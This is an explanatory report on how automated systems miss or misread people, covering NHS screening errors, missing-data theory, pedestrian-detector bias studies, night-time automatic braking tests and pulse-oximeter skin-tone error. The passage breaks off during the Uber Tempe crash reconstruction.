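# How automated systems should serve people they cannot see or who withhold data

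## The ways a person can be missing from an automated system

Automated systems act on what they sense and what they have on file. A self-driving car brakes for the pedestrians its detector registers, a health service's computer invites the patients on its list, and a lender's model scores the applicants who have a credit history. A person who is missing from the input gets worse service or none. Often nobody notices, because an operator would check the same records the person is missing from.

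A person can be missing from an automated system because a routine administrative step was left unfinished, as happened in England. In March 2025 the National Health Service (NHS) wrote to 5,261 people whom it had not invited to routine screening for bowel, breast or cervical cancer, or for a dangerous swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. NHS England's *Action Required* (2025), a letter to family doctors' practices, explains why. When a patient joins a practice, staff look the patient up in a national database, which logs the registration as "in-flight". The practice then sends a further message to a separate registration system. The registration is then either approved or returned by a support office with a reason, in which case the practice has to correct and resubmit it. For these patients, the practice had either never sent the message or never dealt with the returned registration.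 Their registrations stayed in-flight, and the screening computers take only approved ones. Other national programmes needed only the first look-up, so they carried on as normal.

Dalton (2025), the minister for public health, told Parliament that the fault had run since 2008. It was discovered in the summer of 2024, when a small number of people told NHS England that they had not received an invitation. Around ten of the 5,261 patients may have died of a relevant cancer, though according to BBC News' *Thousands miss NHS screenings due to admin error*, it is not clear whether screening could have prevented any of the deaths. The patients were spread across 2,253 practices, an average of just over two each, so no single practice had much of a pattern to notice.

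### Where people drop out

Most automated systems that deal with people use some of these six steps: sense, classify, look up, decide, act and log. Few have all six (the screening computers, for example, have no camera), but the list helps show where a system missed a person.

Sensing includes the camera, radar, microphone or phone that takes in a signal, and the detector, a program that marks where in the signal something of interest lies. This stage misses a person when the street is too dark, a parked van blocks the view, or the detector's training images included few people of a similar shape. Next, classification software labels what was detected as a person, a bicycle or debris. In a vehicle, the software also forecasts where it will move, and mislabeling a pedestrian makes that forecast wrong.

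Looking someone up means searching a database for the record that matches a name, a number or a face. The search can fail even when the record exists. The White House (2014) review of big data gives the example of E-Verify, a federal database that American employers use to check that a new employee may legally work. Identity checks of this sort typically produce more errors for people with several surnames and women who change their name on marriage. In a 2009 evaluation, E-Verify wrongly failed to confirm 0.3% of US citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens at the first attempt. The agencies in charge worked on the problem, and over five years first-attempt mismatches fell by 60% for citizens and 30% for non-citizens.

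At the deciding step, a rule or a model turns the inputs into an output, such as approve, refuse, brake or invite. When an input is missing, some systems fill in a guess and others return no output about the person, which is called a missing prediction. The action can go wrong even after a correct decision, for example when a letter goes to an old address. The last step is the log, which the operator reads afterwards. It normally records what the system did about the people it registered, so anyone who was not registered at the start is missing from the log too.

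### Four kinds of absence

An unsensed person is present, but the system's sensors either don't register them or register them wrongly. For example, a car's detector may miss a pedestrian crossing in front of it at night. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and to whom, by testing detectors.

The sensors detect an unrecognised person, but the software does not treat them as a person or cannot predict their behaviour. Futurism's *DMV’s AI System Says Woman Doesn’t Have a Human Face* retells a Wired story about a woman named Gardiner, who has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a rare genetic disorder of the muscles around the face. When she needed a new photograph at an American licensing office, the camera worked, but the identity software rejected one photograph after another while other people looked on.

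An unrecorded person has no record, or no usable record, in the data a system consults. The 5,261 patients are in the second group. A national database held an entry for each of them, but the screening computers could not use it.

A non-sharer could supply optional data but chooses not to. The economist Catherine Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, describes some who deliberately avoid credit cards or smartphones so as to leave no digital trail. From outside, a non-sharer can be hard to tell from an unrecorded person. For example, NHS patients may opt out of screening invitations, and a patient who has opted out receives no invitation, just like a patient stuck in-flight. The two cases call for nearly opposite responses, because tracking down the stuck patient and sending an invitation corrects a mistake, while doing the same to the patient who opted out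 overrides a decision.

Some people fit more than one heading. Tucker also lists survivors of domestic violence who use aliases. They are non-sharers because they withhold their true names, though hardly by free choice. They may well be unrecorded too, because the alias matches no file, or matches only one of several files that no database links. Some American states have made provision for survivors. California's Safe at Home programme gives them a substitute address for government records and school forms, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *What data privacy protections exist for survivors of domestic violence?* explains. Under a Tennessee statute that Counsel Stack reproduces, an agency that must verify residency before it grants benefits writes to the secretary of state, who replies with a statement on whether the person is eligible, so the agency never needs the home address. A person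 can therefore withhold a fact and still receive a service if the system's designers have provided for it.

### Silent failure

A silent failure produces no error, alert or log entry from which the operator could notice it. A patient waiting for a letter may well still notice that none has come, and in the NHS case it was patients who noticed. Whether a failure is silent also depends on whose records you check. The national database held the in-flight registrations the whole time, and NHS England later used them to work out whom to write to. The screening programmes had no entry for these patients, so for them the failure was silent for sixteen years.

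Software engineers now use the phrase in nearly the same way. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure behind large language models, calls a failure loud if standard monitoring picks it up, as with a crash, a time-out or an error code. It calls a failure silent if the server returns its code for success and passes every health check while the content is wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the term to AI agents that leave a task incomplete without raising any error, and most of the failures in its collection are omissions. (An older usage in computer engineering is narrower, and covers only a system that stops delivering output altogether.)

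It is hard to say how common such failures are because they can go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 53% of the verifiable public AI incidents it examined as silent, but its sample includes only incidents in AI software that somebody had found. *FailureAtlas* notes that silent faults are under-represented in bug reports and post-mortems because nothing flags them, so the true share is, if anything, higher. The usual monitoring tools track error rates, response times and availability, all of which measure responses to requests. A person who never enters the system makes no request, so there is no response to measure.

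Three other things get confused with silent failure. One is the ordinary error, which Gardiner met at the licensing office. It was humiliating, but everyone in the room knew the machine had rejected the picture. Face Equality International, which campaigns for people with facial differences, has collected similar accounts from travellers rejected by automated border gates. One traveller complains that the technology gives no reason. Another describes an officer calling over a colleague to judge whether face and document matched. The officers did not know why the gate had failed, but they knew it had and could respond.

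When a system's output is biased, it returns answers about people, but those answers are systematically worse for some group. An auditor can compare the answers across groups, but has nothing to compare for people about whom the system makes no prediction. Tucker calls this problem algorithmic exclusion. For example, an audit of loan approvals by race or sex can find no disparity even though some applicants were never scored.

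A person can also go missing when a model abstains, meaning that it declines to decide a case and passes it on. Open abstention leaves a trace because the case enters somebody's queue, but it stays open only as long as somebody works through that queue. The support office that returned incomplete NHS registrations acted as a well-designed system should when it cannot settle a case, handing each one to a person with a reason attached. Some practices never acted on the returned registrations, which then failed silently.

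### Counting the people who are not in the log

A hypothetical example shows how much can be missing from a log. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians pass a detector. It misses 2% of the 950 who are on foot and 30% of the 50 who use wheelchairs.

| | Present | Missed | Detected and logged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 950 | 19 | 931 | 2% |
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 34 | 966 | 3.4% |

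The miss rate is the share of people present whom a detector fails to detect. For the whole crowd, it is 34 in 1,000, or 3.4%. A manufacturer with a 5% target would approve this detector without further checks. Wheelchair users are one in twenty people in this crowd and account for 15 of the 34 misses, but they are too few to raise the average much.

An operator who has only the log cannot calculate even the 3.4% miss rate. Each of the log's 966 entries is a person the detector found, so the miss rate in the log is zero, and it would still be zero if the detector had missed half the crowd. The log also underrepresents wheelchair users, who make up 3.6% of the entries but 5% of the people on the street. A planner who relied on it would conclude that fewer of them come this way than really do.

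To get from zero to 3.4%, somebody has to know that 1,000 people were there. Ground truth is this knowledge of who was present, obtained from outside the system under test. It can come from a person counting with a clicker on the kerb, or from a staged trial with a known number of walkers and wheelchair users. A second copy of the same detector wouldn't provide it, because it would tend to miss the same people.

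### Three reasons for a gap in the data

Statisticians sort missing data by why they are missing, and the sorting explains when a gap is harmless.

The mildest kind is called "missing completely at random", which means the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the person or the value. For example, a storage fault might wipe every hundredth entry. The analyst loses some precision, but the remaining entries are still a fair sample.

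In the next kind, the chance of a gap varies, but only with recorded facts. Stef van Buuren's textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone recorded the surface each time, and failures are random within each type of surface, the analyst can compare readings from the same type and correct for the difference. The technical name is "missing at random", which the University of Melbourne's *Missing data* page rightly calls misleading, because it sounds to an ordinary reader like the milder kind. "Missing given other known facts" would be a better label.

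The troublesome kind of missing data is "missing not at random", where the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything else on record. For example, people with very low incomes may leave the income box blank because their income is low. Let $Y$ be the value, $X$ everything else on record, and $R = 1$ if the value is recorded. If $P(R = 1 \mid X, Y)$ depends on neither $X$ nor $Y$, the data are missing completely at random. If it depends on $X$ alone, they are missing at random. If it still depends on $Y$ once $X$ is fixed, they are missing not at random.

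This last kind matters most for people who are absent from automated systems, because the trait that makes them absent is so often the trait one would need to know about. The detector in the example misses people because they use wheelchairs, and the log doesn't show that the people missing from it used wheelchairs. A detector that missed 2% of both groups on a different street, with 950 people on foot and only 36 wheelchair users, would log 931 people on foot and 35 wheelchair users. Those are the same counts as in the example, where the detector misses wheelchair users fifteen times as often as everyone else. Because the two logs are identical, no analysis that uses only the log can show which detector produced it.

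The standard way to handle missing data is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate from similar cases. Van Buuren notes that modern methods generally start by assuming the data are missing at random. They also need an existing record to fill in, and Tucker points out that a person with no data at all has no row in the dataset.

### Overlooked as well as watched

Jonas Lerman's *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (2013) argued that collecting more records makes up for errors only when those errors are random. Lerman was replying to "big data" enthusiasts of the early 2010s, who claimed that with enough records, errors in individual entries would cease to matter. He was concerned about the "nonrandom, systemic omission" of people who generate little data because of their poverty, location or way of life.

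Lerman's essay compares two invented people. One is a professional in Manhattan with a smartphone, several social media accounts, bank cards, loyalty cards and a toll tag in the car, who could hardly stop producing data without moving. The other lives in Camden, New Jersey, works part-time in a restaurant for cash, has no phone or computer, and pays cash on the bus. Privacy law addresses the Manhattanite's situation. Minimisation, notice, consent and anonymity all restrict what a collector may do with a person's data. They don't help the man in Camden, whose problem is that shops, agencies and political campaigns plan around other people's habits. Shops may not open near him, and services may go elsewhere. Lerman therefore treats this exclusion as a separate harm to equality, which would persist even if every privacy problem were solved.

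American equality law does not clearly protect people who are missing from datasets. The poor are not a protected class, and courts deal badly with disadvantages that nobody intended. Lerman proposed a new principle, "data antisubordination", which he summed up as a right not to be forgotten. At a minimum, it would guarantee that people who leave little data are not treated unequally when the state distributes public goods and services. It might also require agencies to consider how their use of data affects people outside the datasets.

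The distinction holds up well, but the essay offers little evidence for it, since the Manhattanite and the man in Camden are both hypothetical and the harm is never measured. In practice, reducing one harm can also worsen the other, because the quickest way to stop overlooking people is to collect more data about them, which is what the privacy lawyers feared. Lerman saw this, and remarked that a law requiring the collection of everyone's information in the name of equality would be a strange one. Having little data on file can also protect a person, as in Tucker's example of the databases that immigration officers use to find undocumented people.

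Writers usually illustrate this argument with Street Bump, Boston's pothole app, though Lerman did not. The app ran on a phone in a moving car, using the accelerometer to detect jolts and GPS to locate them. The city collected the results on a map from which it could schedule repairs. The City of Boston's *Street Bump* page gives as part of the rationale that "everybody has a smartphone", but in 2013 not everybody did. In remarks quoted by Education Week (2013), the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out that smartphones were more common in wealthy areas and less common among older people, so repairs might shift towards streets where younger, wealthier people lived. A street without reports looks the same on such a map as a smooth street, so the city could have missed a whole neighbourhood's potholes without noticing.

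Crawford was describing what could happen, but by April 2014 people were saying it had happened. Nextgov's *Big data policy preview reveals equity concerns* (2014) reported that the app had steered city services to richer parts of town. The White House review, published a month later, contradicts this. According to the review, the developers saw the problem before launch and gave the app first to the city's road inspectors, who cover all districts equally, then later added data from the public as a supplement. Tucker (2023) writes in *Algorithmic exclusion* that the city used only its own staff. The White House version relies on an interview with the app's former project manager, who had some reason to describe the project favorably, but it is the closest to a first-hand account. The pothole app is best read as a failure that someone foresaw and prevented, which makes it a more useful example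 than the popular version.

Residents mostly reported potholes, but the app found sunken manhole covers four times as often, and the city had 1,250 of the worst ones fixed. Like the phone data, complaints come only from the people who send them. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, has since compared residents' reports in Boston with a systematic scan that covers a street whether or not anyone living there has ever complained. In Jamaica Plain, an engaged and tech-savvy neighbourhood, reports rose by 234%. That could mean worse roads or more willing reporters, and it is impossible to tell which from the reports alone.

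## People whom sensors miss or misread

Researchers have measured missed people most thoroughly in pedestrian detection, because street photographs allow for easy ground truth. Someone goes through the pictures, draws a box around every person in them, and compares those boxes with the detector's. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover between them:

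$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Most studies count a person as detected when the predicted box and the labeled box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. If the boxes are the same size, the predicted one can be off to the side by up to a third of its width and still pass. A stricter threshold of 0.75 allows only a seventh. The best-known effect in this field is large under the stricter threshold and close to zero under the looser one.

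### Skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested whether detectors do worse on pedestrians with darker skin. The study used BDD100K, a collection of street scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. Annotators could agree only on people who appeared fairly large in the picture, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people for the main test.

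Wilson and colleagues scored eight versions of two detectors on average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it raises false alarms. When the box drawn around each person had to fit closely, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When a looser fit was allowed, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box could matter if a car uses it to estimate distance, but missing the person entirely would be much worse.

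The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. Leaving out partly hidden people did not close it. Darkness did not explain it either, since scores at night were higher for darker-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them. The training data was another possible cause, because it had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people. Training normally adds up a detector's errors over all examples, so the larger group has more influence on what the detector learns. When the researchers gave darker-skinned examples three times the weight, the strict score for that group rose from 53.5% to 58.3%. The score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%, leaving a gap of about five points.

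The sample was too small for any of these findings to be conclusive. The researchers estimated that a single model's score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points in either direction, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

In a much larger study, *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street photographs. Four were general-purpose detectors that also find cars and traffic lights (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four were specialised for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). Two annotators independently judged each pedestrian's gender and age group from the picture, and a third person settled disagreements. This produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from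 Wilson and colleagues, who had collected them for the BDD100K training images. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, so the miss rates below are for people who were relatively easy to see.

The study exists in more than one version, and the versions disagree about skin tone.

| Average over eight detectors | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
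| Children missed | 46.57% | 43.89% |
| Adults missed | 26.91% | 23.75% |
| Extra misses, children | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Extra misses, women | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Extra misses, darker skin | 7.52 points | −0.44 points |

Each gap is one miss rate minus another, in percentage points. The minus sign in the last row means that in the later version the detectors missed lighter-skinned people very slightly more often.

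YOLOX and RetinaNet account for nearly all of the change. In the first version, YOLOX missed 8.08% of lighter-skinned people and RetinaNet missed 10.76%, but each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people. The average gap for the other six detectors was only a quarter of a percentage point. In the later version, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss between 2% and 5% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast. The miss rates for children are the same in both versions for the four pedestrian-specific detectors but lower in the later version for all four general-purpose detectors, so the team seems to have rerun or rescored the general-purpose group. It is also odd that two different detectors missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people in the first version. A fault in the first evaluation is the most likely explanation, though this is an inference from the tables.

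The early figure is more widely repeated than the correction. Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* reports that detectors are 7.5 percent better with light-skinned pedestrians. Even the later version's introduction lists skin tone among the significant biases, just before it gives the figure of 0.44. That figure is consistent with what Wilson and colleagues found under the loose threshold, which Li and colleagues also used. On the present evidence, research detectors miss darker-skinned people in street photographs about as often as they miss lighter-skinned people. Both studies took their skin-tone data from BDD100K, using different images, so the finding may not hold outside New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

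### Children and low light

The gap for children remained in the later version. The detectors missed children nearly twice as often as adults, and all eight did worse on children.

Better detectors still miss children at a higher rate than adults. CSP, one of the weaker detectors, missed about 37% of adults and 50% of children. Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults but 26% of children, five times the adult rate. A manufacturer that switched from CSP to Faster R-CNN would protect both groups better, but children would make up a larger share of the people still missed.

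The labelled images contained 19,524 adults but only 591 children. Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance had created the gap by discarding adults at random until only a fifth were left. The gap stayed significant for every detector, which rules out the imbalance in the test set as the cause. The check did not test whether imbalance in the training data contributed to the gap.

The team attributes the gap to size. Children take up less of the picture, which gives a detector less visual information, and the people the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of overall distributions of box size. Measuring how much of the gap is due to size would require comparing children with adults who are equally tall in the picture, such as adults standing further away.

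Detection was worse for everyone in the dark. In the first version, the miss rate rose from 20.15% by day to 36.55% at night for men and from 20.03% to 40.05% for women, opening a gap of 3.5 points. The later version still reports that women fare worse in low light, and puts the gap between children and adults at 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night. In the first version, the skin-tone gap also widened at night, to 9.68 points, but this was again due to YOLOX and RetinaNet. The other six detectors missed darker-skinned people about two points less often than lighter-skinned people at night.

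The evidence on contrast and rain is weaker. The first version reported that low contrast made detection worse for women and for darker-skinned people. In the later version, the age gap is 18.32 points at the lowest contrast, 21.05 in the middle and 18.08 at the highest, which shows no clear trend. Rain raised the miss rate for adults from 17.92% to 29.05% but left the age gap at about 21 points. For three detectors the age gap was no longer statistically significant in the rain, which the team took as a sign that rain may reduce bias. But all the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests those images included only about 20 children, so few that even a large gap can fail a significance test.

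### Hidden legs and newer detectors

Posture also affects whether a detector finds someone. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from a car in 31 European cities. The detectors included versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector released in 2025. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as knees, wrists and ears, and noted which were out of sight.

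Hidden legs did the most harm. When a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, the average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher than when it was visible. For shoulders, elbows and wrists the difference was 12.2 points, and for points on the head 4.7. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car has hidden legs and a visible head. (The 21.1 points cannot be pinned on any one joint, because someone whose knees are hidden usually has hidden ankles too.)

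The detectors also missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride. People with their legs together are mostly standing still, for example at a kerb. The detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. This matters because a person crossing the road is side-on to the oncoming car. All of these gaps persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size in the picture cannot fully explain them.

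Miss rates in the study also depended heavily on a setting that the designer chooses, the minimum confidence score a detector must give a box before it counts. The larger version of YOLOv12 missed 5.5% of people when every box counted, 18.9% with a minimum of 0.25, and 51.3% with a minimum of 0.75. A lower minimum finds more people but produces more false alarms, which are also dangerous when they make a car brake hard. A newer detector is not necessarily fairer. Cascade R-CNN, an older design whose makers had trained this version on pedestrian images, had the smallest gaps between groups, and its miss rate rose only from 1.2% to 10.8% over the same range.

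Extra training on street scenes with pedestrians also helped the small version of YOLOv12, reducing the penalty for a hidden left ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points at the 0.25 setting. But the model's overall miss rate at that setting rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, so part of the improvement in fairness came from missing more of the people who had been easy to detect.

(*Beyond Overall Accuracy* also repeats a claim that detectors are 2.8% less precise on darker-skinned people in low light. Wilson and colleagues found that gap over day and night together, and at night it ran the other way.)

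### Wheelchairs and canes

None of these studies tested detectors on disabled people. Li and colleagues left disability out because annotators cannot identify it consistently from a car's camera. That is true of many disabilities, but wheelchairs are easy to see. The bigger obstacle is that the standard street-image datasets contain so few wheelchairs. *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023) describes people with mobility aids as highly underrepresented in the common datasets, if they appear at all.

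Researchers have responded by staging the scenes themselves. Mohr and colleagues filmed 34 able-bodied volunteers using wheelchairs, wheeled walkers, crutches and canes at a crossroads on their campus in Graz. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed graduate students in a Montreal car park from a four-metre pole as they took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The researchers labelled about 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian, trained seven detectors on some of the images and tested them on the rest.

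After this training, wheelchair users were easier to detect than people on foot. YOLOX, the best detector overall, had an average precision of 72.2% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs and 44.1% for pedestrians without an aid. Cane users were by far the hardest to detect. YOLOX scored 8.8% on them, and the highest score among the seven detectors was 14.0%.

The score counts a wrong label as an error, so it does not show that the detectors failed to detect nine out of ten cane users. The most common error was to label a cane user as a pedestrian without an aid, presumably because a cane is so thin. A car that brakes for pedestrians would brake under either label. The mistake would matter more at a crossing that gives slower walkers extra time.

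The wheelchair result is encouraging because it suggests that a wheelchair's shape doesn't prevent a camera system from detecting it, and that the shortage of training images is a large part of the problem. But the test was very easy. All the filming took place on one day in one car park, so the same few wheelchairs appeared in both the training and test images. All seven detectors had also been trained on the new images, so the study doesn't show how well an ordinary detector, with few or no wheelchairs in its training data, performs on a real street. That figure would be better than the invented 30% in the earlier log example.

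Human drivers are not a reassuring benchmark. *Wheelchair Users Are More Likely to Be Killed in Traffic* (CityLab, 2015) reports Georgetown University research that found pedestrians in wheelchairs were a third more likely than the general public to be killed on the road. This was difficult to establish because police reports often leave out whether the victim was using a wheelchair.

### Reflective clothing at night

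The studies described so far tested software on stored images, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested complete cars. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) describes how the researchers drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. All three cars had automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop the car if the driver doesn't.

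The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing had either no extra light or portable lights that provided 10 lux or the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of the runs, the Mazda in 88%, and the Subaru in just one run.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, where 100% would be a full stop:

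| Car and added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips under any lighting. Road workers wear strips in a similar pattern because the strips move with the wearer's joints, and drivers quickly recognise that movement as a person. Wearing them may nevertheless make workers less safe around some automatic brakes.

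The rest of the table shows no consistent benefit from more light or brighter clothes. With more light, the Mazda did better when the dummy wore black but slightly worse when it wore white. The Honda did better with the white outfit at 10 lux than at 20. Kidd and Spivey conclude that either the hardware is inadequate or the detection software is too brittle to handle the variation in people's appearance at night. IIHS could not determine why the strips caused trouble.

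The Subaru came to a full stop in every combination except strips at 10 lux, where it slowed by 82%. So a car on sale in 2023 could already handle these conditions, and the other two models' failures were not due to a limit of the technology. The test used only three models and one adult dummy, so it can't show how common the problem is across the market.

IIHS has also studied real crashes and found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. The reduction on other roads must therefore be greater. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the technology does least where people are most likely to die, which a buyer could not tell from the overall figure. IIHS ratings now put more emphasis on performance at night, and manufacturers have started to respond.

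### From camera images to whole vehicles

Carmakers don't publish the details of their pedestrian detection. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, told reporters that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems as the study, so "we can be quite sure" that their systems have the same biases, according to Government Technology. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, because the skin-tone bias mostly disappeared from the study. Manufacturers also train their detectors on their own images, and the experiments with weighting and extra training show that this can change the gaps considerably.

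A detector that misses a pedestrian in one photograph may still detect them in another, since a car's camera takes many pictures as it approaches. If a detector missed a child in 44% of pictures and the misses were independent, it would miss the child ten times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Real pictures are far from independent, because whatever hid the child in one, such as darkness or a parked car, is usually still there in the next. The true chance of missing the child in all ten is somewhere between 0.03% and 44%, and tests on single photographs can't narrow that range.

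Many self-driving cars also carry lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and it works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar does the same with radio waves, which also get through rain and fog fairly well. Either may pick up a child whom the camera has missed. But a small body returns fewer laser pulses than a large one, dark materials reflect less of each pulse, and radar gives only a coarse outline. Adding these sensors could therefore narrow a gap in detection between groups that was found in camera images, or it could put a different group at a disadvantage.

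Camera studies are most useful for deciding whom to include in tests of a complete vehicle, and they strongly support including children, people whose legs are hidden and people in the dark. They can't show how often a vehicle with lidar and radar would hit any of these people. That also depends on how the software responds to a person it has detected, and some robotaxi crashes began at that step.

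### A wrong reading that looks normal

A detector that misses someone produces no output about them. Other sensors return a wrong but plausible value. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying.

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs more infrared light when it is loaded with oxygen and more red light when it is not. Skin and bone absorb light as well, but they do so steadily, whereas the amount of blood in the arteries rises and falls with each heartbeat. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal (AC) by the steady part (DC) and compares the two colours:

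$$R = \frac{AC_{\text{red}} / DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}} / DC_{\text{infrared}}}$$

A low $R$ means plenty of oxygen. The device converts $R$ into a percentage using a calibration curve, which the manufacturer made by comparing $R$ with blood samples from volunteers.

Skin colour does not quite cancel out of a pulse oximeter reading, although in principle it should, because pigment absorbs the same share of light throughout the heartbeat. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) traces the error to light sources that emit a spread of wavelengths instead of a single one. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly, so it changes the mix of light that reaches the blood, and the calibration curve no longer fits. The paper proposes using single-wavelength sources, but its evidence comes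 from modelling based on published error figures. Poor circulation, cold or thick skin and nail polish can also disturb a reading.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, which measure oxygen directly. They looked at patients whose oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that doesn't usually cause alarm. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. Doctors use such readings to decide whom to admit and who needs oxygen at home, so a falsely high reading can lead them to send a seriously ill person away without treatment.

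These patients are unsensed, as this report uses the term, because the sensor registers them wrongly. The chart shows a number like any other, so a nurse has no reason to doubt it. Methods for handling missing data don't help, since no data is missing. Staff can discover the error only by taking arterial blood, which they are less likely to do when the reading looks fine.

More recent work measures skin tone directly instead of relying on race. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five models that the NHS had given to Covid patients to use at home. It used 11,018 pairs of oximeter readings and blood tests from critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units, and measured skin tone with a handheld instrument. All five models read too high when oxygen was low, an error that is dangerous for patients of any skin tone.

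Regulators have been slow to address pulse oximeters' trouble with darker skin. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that the first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test a device on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 it proposed raising the minimum to 150 people. MedTech Dive reports that the proposal divides participants into three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter in each.

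Suppose a device gives dangerously high readings to 11.7% of people with dark skin. A trial with two dark-skinned participants would include nobody affected 78% of the time ($0.883^2$). With 38 dark-skinned participants, about a quarter of 150, that would happen less than 1% of the time. These are not the actual odds, because real trials take many readings from each volunteer, but two participants were still too few.

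The draft would also have manufacturers state on the label that a device has proved accurate across skin tones. According to Undark (2025), the FDA proposed to publish a list of the devices that pass and expected some existing models to qualify without major changes. But the FDA's draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, is non-binding and is marked "Not for Implementation". In June 2026 the FDA website still listed it as a draft that would replace the 2013 guidance once final.

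Even final guidance may not change much if it stays voluntary. A JAMA study, reported by Sleep Review, searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested on darker skin without mentioning it, but a hospital choosing between oximeters could not tell from the summary.

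## People detected but not treated as people

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and none of the car's sensors had failed. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

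### Tempe, 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software predicted movement. The software labeled each object and assigned it the usual goal of things with that label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along the lane. It then adjusted the prediction using the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it.

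Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's history and treated it as newly detected. The software also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It predicted that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
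| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Staying still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

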